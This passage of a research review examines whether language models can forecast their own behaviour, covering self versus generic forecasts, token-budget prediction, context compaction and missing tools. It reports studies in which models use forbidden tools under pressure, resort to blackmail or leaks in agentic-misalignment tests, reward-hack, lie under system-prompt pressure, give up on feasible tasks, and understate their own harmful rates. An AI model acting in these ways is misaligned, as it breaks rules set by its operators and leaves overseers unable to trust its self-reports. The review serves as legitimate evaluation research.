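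Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. He scored each model by the additional changes it made, as a share of those it could have made:

score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

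A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game gains 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so it scores 50%. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Ackerman checked whether models could have succeeded without anticipating their answers, either because they guessed at random, picked implausible options or made their choices noisier. He could run these checks only on multiple-choice questions and with models whose answer probabilities were available. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. For example, when they changed their answers, they chose the option they had originally ranked second more often than they would by chance.

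The low scores are harder to interpret. A model with no idea of its earlier answer could choose randomly among the four options and still differ from it 75% of the time, but every model changed its answers much less often. Models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure about. They may have failed to anticipate their confident answers, or anticipated them but kept them because they still seemed right. An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that more insistent instructions raised change rates by 3.0 and 4.4 percentage points on two sets of questions. This suggests the score partly measures how readily models follow instructions.

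Another of Ackerman's games tests whether models can predict if they will answer a question correctly. A model can answer the question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Many models were more likely to pass questions they had previously got wrong, but the relationship was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to outscore its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two sets of questions.

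When models chose to answer in this game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, although nothing relevant had changed. A forecast made in one conversation can therefore be wrong about another only because the surrounding text is different. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) has since tested whether models can represent their own knowledge and beliefs as well as those of others, and reports specific weaknesses in how they represent themselves.

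### From one answer to a whole run

When a model forecasts its answer to a single prompt, it usually has the whole prompt, and so everything that will determine the answer apart from randomness and differences in wording. Even if it makes the forecast before reasoning step by step, it will generate that reasoning by itself.

An agent's behaviour also depends on information that arrives during the run. Suppose an agent will ask the user for help if a search fails and finish the task alone if the search succeeds. The probability that it asks for help is then the probability that the search fails. If the agent correctly predicts its response to each outcome but puts the chance of failure at 10% when it is really 50%, it will underestimate how often it asks for help by 40 percentage points, entirely because it misjudged how reliable the search is.

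Each step also changes the conditions for the next, because tool results and mistakes accumulate in the context window. By the twentieth step, the agent is responding to a text that did not exist when it made its forecast. If irrelevant changes in wording can alter answers to multiple-choice questions, these much larger changes could alter an agent's decisions too.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out long contexts, tools, memory and multi-turn conversations. They did build a harder task, in which a simulated conversation is edited partway through and the model predicts how a judge will score its behaviour after the edit, without seeing the rest of the conversation. But they used this task for training, and their main results measure how that training affects the model's answers to questions about single prompts.

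## Is a model's forecast about itself or about AI assistants in general?

When a model forecasts how often it would do something across many situations, its answer mostly reflects a general picture of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar reached this conclusion by asking models the same questions about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general". The answers about AI agents in general predicted each model's behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering.

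### How the test works

The researchers ran nine evaluations. One is the pushback test from the first section, which measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It covers 57 MMLU subjects, with 20 questions each. To get a forecast, the researchers described the situation, named the subject, and asked the model how many times out of 100 it would switch from a correct answer to the user's. They used 34 subjects to choose settings for each forecasting method, then ran the final test once on the other 23, correlating forecasts with measured rates across subjects.

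Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, which does not rank the subjects, so the study counts the correlation as zero. When Llama saw the exam questions, its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The other models' average rate of giving up correct answers predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.37.

The other evaluations follow the same pattern with different behaviours.

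| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | Situations in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer under pushback | 23 |
| Capability | Answers exam questions correctly | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Picks an option it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Favours some demographic groups in decisions such as loans or parole | 33 |
| MASK | Asserts something it does not believe when a system prompt pressures it to | 9 |
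| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing | 10 |
| τ²-bench, violations | As an airline's agent, makes a change that the airline's policy forbids | 7 |
| τ²-bench, handovers | In the same runs, transfers the customer to a human | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | Resorts to blackmail, leaks information or lets someone die when its goal is under threat | 24 |

The researchers tested twelve model entries from six laboratories between June and August 2026. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the rest were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

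### More information helps, whoever receives it

The study compared fifteen forecasting methods. The most informative ones differ in what the forecaster knows and whose behaviour the question concerns.

| Information available | Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
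| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured rates | Their average, without asking any model | 0.53 |

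Models given only a description did better when they had to choose which of two situations they were more likely to act in (0.22), a question they could answer without stating an incriminating rate. Asking which of two values they would put first helped less (0.09).

A model's own record improved its forecasts, but the outside analyst made better use of the same record. The analyst might have been a more capable reader, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. The models predicted their own behaviour (0.24) no better than the others' (0.25).

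The score of 0.35 for the other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from averaging several forecasts, which cancels some of the errors in each. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers about itself and tests them against its own behaviour and against other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

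### How much is there to know about one model?

If every model behaved alike, a generic forecast would be as good as the best possible self-forecast. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model, starting with the noise ceiling. They simulated pairs of repeat measurements from each model's measured rates and took the square root of the agreement between the pairs. An agreement of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.8.

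They then compared the ceiling, *c*, with the correlation *r* between a model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56, so the other models' behaviour leaves 56% of the reliable variation unexplained. The share was about 0.04 for Capability, because the same subjects tend to be hard for different models. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and 0.97 for τ²-bench violations.

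If a model predicts no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general, that is therefore weak evidence on Capability and much stronger evidence on DiscrimEval. On DiscrimEval, a model that had seen the test items scored 0.26 on both questions. The shares are rough upper limits, since they depend on which other models are in the comparison, and some of the remaining variation may be impossible for any model to report.

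After the researchers statistically removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, forecasts based on the exact items still correlated weakly with behaviour (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge or from a sensible reading of the items that the other models' behaviour does not capture.

### Taking "you" out of the question

When models were shown the exact items, their forecasts scored 0.03 lower if the question asked about "you" than if it asked about AI agents in general (interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher). Any advantage of asking a model about itself is therefore likely to be very small.

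The descriptions still addressed the model as "you", so it might have imagined itself even when the final question was about AI agents in general. To check this, the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person and retested the six smaller models. With the exact items, the scores were 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about AI agents in general. With only a description, they were 0.07 and 0.06. The advantage of asking about AI agents in general in the description-only test thus depends on the wording, but asking about the model itself did not produce a better forecast in either version.

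The models treated the two questions differently. When the description was addressed to "you", 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the zeros as statements of policy. On their reading, a model asked about itself replies that it would not do such a thing, but it estimates a frequency when asked about typical agents. The situations also ranked somewhat differently in the two sets of answers, but the differences between them did not correspond to what was distinctive about the model's behaviour.

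Another check linked these forecasts to single-prompt prediction. The researchers showed models exam questions and asked how well another, named model would do on them. The forecasts fitted the forecasting model's own accuracy better than the named model's (0.28 against 0.21). A model that can see the question may partly work out its own answer and use that to predict any model it is asked about. This would be a form of access to its own behaviour, but the related self-advantage on Capability largely disappeared in the final test.

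Two other experiments also failed to find privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers or each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at judging other models'.

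### The flattering shift

In six evaluations, a higher rate means more harmful behaviour. When models saw only a description of these evaluations, they forecast rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. The table shows the forecast minus the measured rate for the description-only questions, so a negative number means the model underestimated the rate of harmful behaviour.

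| Evaluation | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| τ²-bench, violations | −12 | −5 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |

On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on a model, the models' forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher than their forecasts for AI agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. The pattern resembles Epley and Dunning's finding that people overestimate their own generosity more than other people's.

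However, the more flattering forecast is sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, models' forecasts about themselves were nearly right on average, while their forecasts about AI agents in general were far too pessimistic. Across all nine evaluations, the generic question reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the typical error, ignoring direction, rose slightly from 25 points to 27. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question with the exact items as the best calibrated. That version reduces the average understatement to 2 points but doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate.

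The averages also leave out some cases in which a model correctly forecast that it would never show the behaviour. The researchers excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine of them because the model never showed the behaviour in any test situation. On PropensityBench, every model forecast 0%, and three of the twelve entries (both versions of GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning) never used the forbidden tool. Including these three would reduce the average understatement from 42 percentage points to about 32.

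The size of the shift depends on how bad the behaviour sounds. When the researchers explained that the reward-hacking test measures whether a model picks a wrong answer to gain points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. The fuller description seems to have made the models less likely to acknowledge the behaviour, although it should have helped them forecast it.

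So models may know more than they report. Repeated forecasts agreed closely with each other, so random answering does not explain the poor results. The researchers also tried a survey technique that lets respondents say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which, but it recovered no useful signal. They acknowledge that these checks cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They added the comparison of flattering shifts after seeing the final results, though they had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates.

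### Do more capable models know themselves better?

The researchers compared the frontier models with the smaller ones on the four evaluations where frontier behaviour varied enough to predict: DiscrimEval, Capability, sycophancy and reward hacking. When the models were given only a description, the frontier models' forecasts about themselves scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). This shows no clear improvement but doesn't rule out a substantial one, because such forecasts scored only 0.04 on average and the interval extends to 0.17. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to score higher (*r* = 0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

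Turning on reasoning improved models' forecasts about AI agents in general more than their forecasts about themselves. Scores for self-forecasts made from the exact items rose by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while scores for forecasts about AI agents in general rose by 0.26 and 0.28, respectively. Reasoning seems to have helped the models work out what an AI assistant would do in the situation, although the researchers tested it only at low effort.

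### Forecasting a long run from its first moments

Four of the evaluations involve agents: PropensityBench, the two based on τ²-bench, and agentic misalignment. In these, even the best-informed forecaster saw only a description of the test and the opening state of the run, not the later messages, tool results or decisions. Blandfort and Pawar say weak forecasts here may occur because long interactions are hard to foresee, but they leave the question unresolved.

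*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can happen after a scenario begins. An agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and is told that either would complete the task, but the safe tool always returns an error. Twelve messages then add pressure, for example by moving up a deadline or threatening to replace the agent. The agent can take up to 12 turns before the first message and after each one, for a maximum of 156 turns, all of which remain in its context. In the main test, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios, even though the models almost unanimously said that the forbidden tools were unsafe.

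The four evaluations give different answers about whether the length of the run explains the weak forecasts:

- On PropensityBench, forecasts from the opening state scored 0.06 when they were about the model and 0.43 when they were about AI agents in general. The opening state and the description of the test therefore contained useful information, and models failed to use it when the question was about themselves.
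- On τ²-bench violations, no method did well, and even the other models' measured behaviour scored −0.09. The length of the run could be to blame, but so could the small sample. With only seven situations, a single model's correlation can reach about 0.75 in either direction by chance.
- On τ²-bench handovers, forecasts about the model scored 0.22 and forecasts about AI agents in general scored 0.02. This is the clearest case in favour of asking about "you", but it rests on the same seven situations.
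- On agentic misalignment, the forecaster saw the full system prompt and every email in the scenario. Models still forecast rates near 0%, although some behaved harmfully in as many as 85% of runs in some situations. Missing information is a weak explanation here.

For agentic misalignment, testing the model produced better forecasts than asking it to predict its own behaviour. The researchers had another model write new scenarios from a short description, then ran the tested model on them and used the results as the forecast. This method scored 0.56, though it averaged only 0.14 across all nine evaluations. When the scenario writer saw the original prompts, the score fell to 0.27, because it copied their email format but rarely recreated the pressure that led to harmful choices.

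### Poor prediction and under-adjustment

These results show that models predict themselves poorly, but the results don't isolate under-adjustment. That would require a forecast and a measured rate both with and without a constraint. Blandfort and Pawar compared forecasts across scenarios but did not report what the same models forecast or did without pressure, and each PropensityBench rate combines runs under all six kinds of pressure.

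The flat denials on PropensityBench do imply a minimum for under-adjustment, which the first section defined as (y₀ − y₁) − (f₀ − f₁). A model that forecasts 0% use of the forbidden tool is forecasting that it will avoid the tool in 100% of runs. If the forecast under pressure, f₁, is 100%, the forecast without pressure, f₀, cannot be higher, so f₀ − f₁ is zero or negative. Under-adjustment is then at least y₀ − y₁, the full effect of the pressure on behaviour.

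Two findings suggest that this minimum is often well above zero. After reading a full description of how the pressure escalates, five of the six smaller models still forecast that they would never use the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues found that most safety-trained models rarely used forbidden tools without pressure (OpenAI's o3 did so in 2.2% of scenarios) but used them much more often under pressure. Most of the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested are newer than that study, however, so the two sets of results cannot be combined into a figure for any one model. A forecast of zero may also be a refusal to admit that the model would use the tool rather than a real estimate, so even a large minimum would not show why the forecast did not change.

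### Models that can describe what training changed

*Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) appears to contradict *Strangers to Themselves*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky gambles or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour to them. The models could often describe it afterwards.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. They asked the models questions such as whether they preferred risk or safety, and counted how many answers matched the training. All the answers matched for a model trained to take risks, 82% to 85% matched for a model trained to write insecure code, and 56% to 72% matched for models trained to manipulate someone into saying a secret word.

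Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost the same rates by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal computations. The pattern for risk had little effect on answers about insecure code, and vice versa. They suggest that the models may be adopting a persona for each context rather than developing a unified self-awareness. A pattern that pushes a model towards risk could affect both its gambles and its answers about risk, even if the model has no record of how it gambles.

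Models' self-descriptions can also change when retraining changes their behaviour again. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

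The trivia models' self-ratings matched their behaviour less closely after retraining. On scales from 0 to 1, their measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The scales are not directly comparable, partly because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, the self-ratings suggested a much fuller recovery than the behaviour did.

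Other work also finds such reports unreliable. In the recipe experiment from the first section, training made models follow rules but also made them worse at listing those rules. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small add-on that trains models to report what they have learned, because their reports are unreliable without it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested that add-on on seven implanted behaviours in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. It missed some entirely and reported wrong ones instead. Their own version detected all seven, with about half as many false reports.

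The two lines of research are compatible because they test different things. Betley and colleagues gave models a strong, consistent tendency that set them apart from ordinary assistants, then asked the models about its general direction. Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied models as their developers released them, and asked them to predict rates that vary from one situation to the next. A model could correctly say that it takes risks and still be unable to say which gambles it would refuse. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, fine-tuning a model on its own measured rates improved some forecasts, but the gains were narrow.

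The fine-tuning studies also need the control that makes *Strangers to Themselves* informative. A model trained to be harmful may give harmful or negative answers to almost any question, including one about its own character. Vaugrante and colleagues did not report asking their models how harmful AI assistants are in general. If those ratings rose and fell with the self-ratings, the self-ratings would show that training had changed the models' answers, but not that the models could tell themselves apart from other assistants.

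## Do models allow for limits on tokens, context and money?

Agents usually underestimate how many tokens a task will use. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and developers pay for them. Agents also tend not to recognise that a run will fail until they have used most of the budget. But researchers have mainly compared forecasts with the number of tokens agents use when there is no limit. This tests whether models can predict their token use, which is only part of predicting how a limit would change their behaviour.

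### Why an agent's cost is hard to foresee

At each step, the software around an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, including every file and tool result. A long file that the agent opens early on therefore adds to the cost of every later step. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a system that forecasts token use, relies on an exact formula for this effect. If one part of a run lengthens the context by *g* tokens and *n* calls to the model follow, then

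extra cost = *n* × *g*

A 5,000-token file with 30 calls still to come adds 150,000 tokens.

Total cost therefore grows faster than the number of steps. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 at every call would read 580,000 tokens in 20 calls and 1,960,000 in 40. Someone who expected 20 calls when the agent needed 40 would underestimate the tokens by 70%. Most tokens in real runs are also input. When Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check each fix, input made up 99% of the tokens.

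The number of calls is hard to predict because it depends on what the tools return. An agent may fix a bug with a single edit on one attempt and go through several rounds of failed tests on the next. Ouyang and colleagues report that token use can differ by more than a factor of ten between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found differences of up to a factor of thirty, although on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

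No forecaster can remove the variation in token use between attempts at the same task. If an agent uses 200,000 tokens on half its attempts and 400,000 on the other half, any single forecast between those figures is wrong by 100,000 tokens on average.

A task's apparent difficulty is also a weak guide to its token use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between token use and experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a person. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

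### Coding agents that forecast their own token use

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to forecast their own token use on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. Each agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but had to produce an estimate instead of a fix. The researchers instructed it to break the work into phases, such as reading, debugging and checking, and to estimate input and output tokens separately, and gave it a worked example written by a person. They collected three forecasts per model for each issue and compared them with the tokens the model used in real runs.

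The models' forecasts correlated only weakly with their actual token use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest correlation for output tokens, at 0.39, and Kimi K2 had the highest for input tokens, at 0.38. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder had similar correlations, newer Claude Sonnet models did better than older ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in token use between tasks. Bai and colleagues do not report a noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much better a forecaster could have done.

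All eight models underestimated their token use. The problem was worst for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached millions. Counting each file once, instead of once for every later call, would produce this kind of error, but the researchers did not test that explanation. They did test whether the worked example, whose estimate came to about 1.27 million tokens, had lowered the forecasts. Without it, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 followed the instructions. Both underestimated by even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

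Spending more on the forecast did not reliably improve it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on forecasting a task as on doing it, so running the task once would have been cheaper and more informative. Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third of the task's cost on its forecast, and GPT-5.2 less than 6%.

Ouyang and colleagues adapted this method and compared the model's forecasts with the median for other tasks and with their own predictor, a set of statistical models trained on records of past runs. The table shows the average error, in tokens, for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified.

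| Source of the forecast | Total use, forecast before the run | Remaining use, forecast during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of other tasks | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| GPT-5.4 itself | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| Trained predictor | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the run, GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate as the trained predictor, which suggests that much of the error at that stage is hard to avoid. During the run, the trained predictor's error was 38% smaller than that of the median guess, while GPT-5.4's was only 3% smaller. GPT-5.4 seems to have made little use of the record of the run so far. The comparison somewhat favours the trained predictor, which had also learned from many earlier runs that GPT-5.4 had no record of.

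The agents' ranges were also too narrow. On tasks that the researchers repeated many times, agents gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time. Ranges given before a run contained it 53% of the time, and those given during a run contained it 77% of the time.

### Asking again at every step

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four environments and asked for a new forecast after almost every turn, because a single forecast at the start cannot show whether an agent notices that a run is going badly.

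| Environment | What the agent does | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes two boxes onto targets in a grid, where a wrong push can be irreversible | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answers questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fixes software issues in up to 160 turns | A token budget based on the median for each set of runs |
| Warehouse | Manages an electronics distributor's stock and cash for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

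Their method separates forecasting from doing the task:

1. Record a complete run, including the cost of each turn and whether the agent succeeded.
2. Show the same model the run up to a certain turn, with a summary of what it has spent so far.
3. Ask whether it can still finish within the budget. If so, it gives a lower and an upper limit for what it still needs. If not, it answers "impossible".
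4. Compare the answer with what happened in the rest of the recorded run, then repeat for the other turns.

The forecasts come after the run, so the tokens used to make them do not add to its cost. The researchers recorded 128 runs per model in each environment except SWE-bench, where they recorded 64.

They scored the ranges only on successful runs. A range that contains the true remaining cost scores

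1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / true remaining cost

with a minimum of zero. A range that misses the true cost scores zero, as does a wrong "impossible". Suppose an agent partway through a Sokoban puzzle forecasts that it needs 600 to 900 more tokens. If it goes on to use 800, the score is 1 − 300/800 = 0.625. If it uses 1,000, the score is zero. A forecast of 200 to 1,100 tokens would have contained both figures but scored only 0.1 for the second and nothing for the first, because a range wider than the true cost earns no credit.

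The next table shows how often the ranges contained the true remaining cost.

| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 23% | 30% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36% | 21% | 44% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 21% | 23% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 0% | 7% | 17% |

Models that were better at a task were not always better at predicting its cost. On Search-R1, Opus answered more questions correctly than Sonnet (76% to 71%), but Sonnet's predicted ranges contained the true cost more often.

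The prompts called for the tightest possible ranges and set no confidence level, so these low figures do not by themselves show overconfidence. The direction of the misses is more informative, because an unbiased forecaster would miss about equally often on each side. Lin and colleagues report that in all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it (one caption in the paper gives this result only for most models). Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models came closest to balance. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Losing count cannot explain the bias, because the prompts listed what the agent had already used.

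Later forecasts were not reliably better than early ones. Lin and colleagues scored how well models predicted which runs would succeed within the budget, where 100% is perfect. On Sokoban, Gemini scored 40% on the first turn and 62% over all turns, but on SWE-bench, Qwen scored 48% on the first turn and 35% over all turns.

Models were slow to recognise that a run was failing. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the final fifth of the run. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run the first time the model answered "impossible" could save tokens. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi K2 but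 less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

These warnings are only partly about budgets. A run counted as impossible if the agent failed for any reason, including giving a wrong answer after using little of its budget. A missing warning can therefore mean that the agent overestimated its ability, even if it correctly judged how much of the budget it would use. Short runs also left little time for a warning. On Search-R1, GPT-5.2, Sonnet and Gemini never flagged a failing run, but their runs averaged only about two to four turns.

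### Foreseeing a cost and allowing for a cap

*BAGEN* tests forecasts of cost. It reports that the agents did the tasks without any budget constraint, and that the researchers introduced the budget only when they asked for forecasts. However, an appendix describes token caps in Sokoban and Search-R1, so a cap may have cut some of those runs short. Either way, the study cannot measure under-adjustment, because the researchers did not run the same tasks with and without a cap or ask how the agents would behave differently under one.

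Its results do give a reason to expect some of what Poon and colleagues call discounting. Suppose an agent believes that a task needs 300,000 tokens when it needs 600,000. A cap of 400,000 will look harmless to the agent, so its forecast of success will barely fall, even though the cap would stop it before it finished.

But an agent may work differently when it knows about a cap. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's most expensive runs on a task contained many repeated views and edits of the same files, and that accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost. If a cap mainly removed this repetition, forecasts based on uncapped costs could underestimate the agent's success. Researchers would have to run the agent under the cap to find out.

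Money adds another difficulty because different kinds of token have different prices. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues analysed, the largest expense was text that the provider had already processed and stored. Such text is the cheapest per token, but the agent reread a great deal of it. A developer who sets a limit in dollars therefore needs a separate forecast for each kind of token.

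### Misjudging the room that is left

To allow for a full context window, an agent has to know roughly how full it is. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave three models prompts of different lengths and asked how many tokens each prompt contained. It reports that GPT-5.4 came closest and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, an error that would make an agent think it has more room than it does. For longer prompts, the models often gave the same few figures, such as 9,800 tokens. Stating the token count partway through the prompt improved the estimates, especially when the count appeared near the end. Developers can supply such a count automatically, so this error is easier to fix than a poor forecast of future costs.

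Models may also have information about length that they do not report. *How Much is Left?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens left in an answer can be read from a model's internal state with a simple linear formula. This finding applies to a single answer, not to an agent's whole run.

Some models react too strongly to a limit. Engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, coined the term "context anxiety" for Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limit. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk and takes 4,095 moves for twelve disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, but some models gave up on the grounds that the solution would be too long. Giving up for this reason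 accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a model's reasoning contained such a worry, after the researchers controlled for the model and the number of disks. Igbinedion and colleagues also found that the models overestimated their token use by about 24% when they had expressed worry and underestimated it by 19% when they had not.

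The researchers asked for these estimates after the model had answered, so they are not forecasts. The question was how many tokens the solution had required, so a model that gave up may have been estimating the length of a full solution it never wrote. Four of the six models were also older than any of those in *BAGEN*. Still, the study shows that an agent can treat a limit as an obstacle even when it has enough room. An agent that expects to run out of room may stop early and fail, and its forecast of failure will then look accurate even though the limit would not have stopped it.

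### Losing earlier instructions

When a conversation outgrows the context window, many agents replace it with a shorter version, which is all the model has to work from afterwards. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this process, known as compaction, as summarising the agent's record or selecting part of it. *KVMem* (2026) explains that this can cause trouble later because the agent has to choose what to keep before it is clear which details it will need.

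User instructions are among the things that disappear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before compaction. About 81% survived, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often recover a product requirement from its own unfinished work, but it has no such reminder of instructions about how to behave. In a separate experiment in the same paper, agents lost rules even though the summary prompt asked for the user's constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone repeats it. If each summary kept 64% of the remaining rules, 26% would survive three summaries.

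In the experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents respected their limits when the summary included them and mostly broke them when it did not. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared agents' next actions after a summary with those given the full history, and found that agents with a summary more often kept working when they should have finished. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which models followed prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grew longer, even without compaction.

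No published study appears to have asked models to predict these losses. A model that makes a forecast at the start of a job has the instruction in its context, but it may be working without that instruction several hours later. The forecast "I will not change the configuration files" could therefore be accurate early in a run but poor later. To allow for compaction, the model would have to predict which instructions a future summary will leave out and what it would do without them.

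## Do models allow for missing tools and hard tasks?

Agents expect to complete far more hard tasks than they do, and some agree to start a task after losing a tool it requires. The results on hard tasks mostly show baseline optimism, because researchers compared forecasts with outcomes at only one level of difficulty. Experiments that remove a tool come closer to measuring under-adjustment, because they start with tasks that agents could complete with the tool. But researchers have tested whether agents notice that a tool is missing, and have not asked them to predict what they would do without it.

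### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, and had three models attempt them. A separate instance of the same model made the forecasts. It could read the project's files and history but could not edit anything or run code. Before the work, this forecaster saw only the task and the project. During the work it saw the agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the agent's proposed code changes).

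| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The forecasts that models made before starting work were too high by 35 percentage points for GPT, 77 for Gemini and 37 for Claude. Gemini's forecasts were so close to 100% that they barely distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

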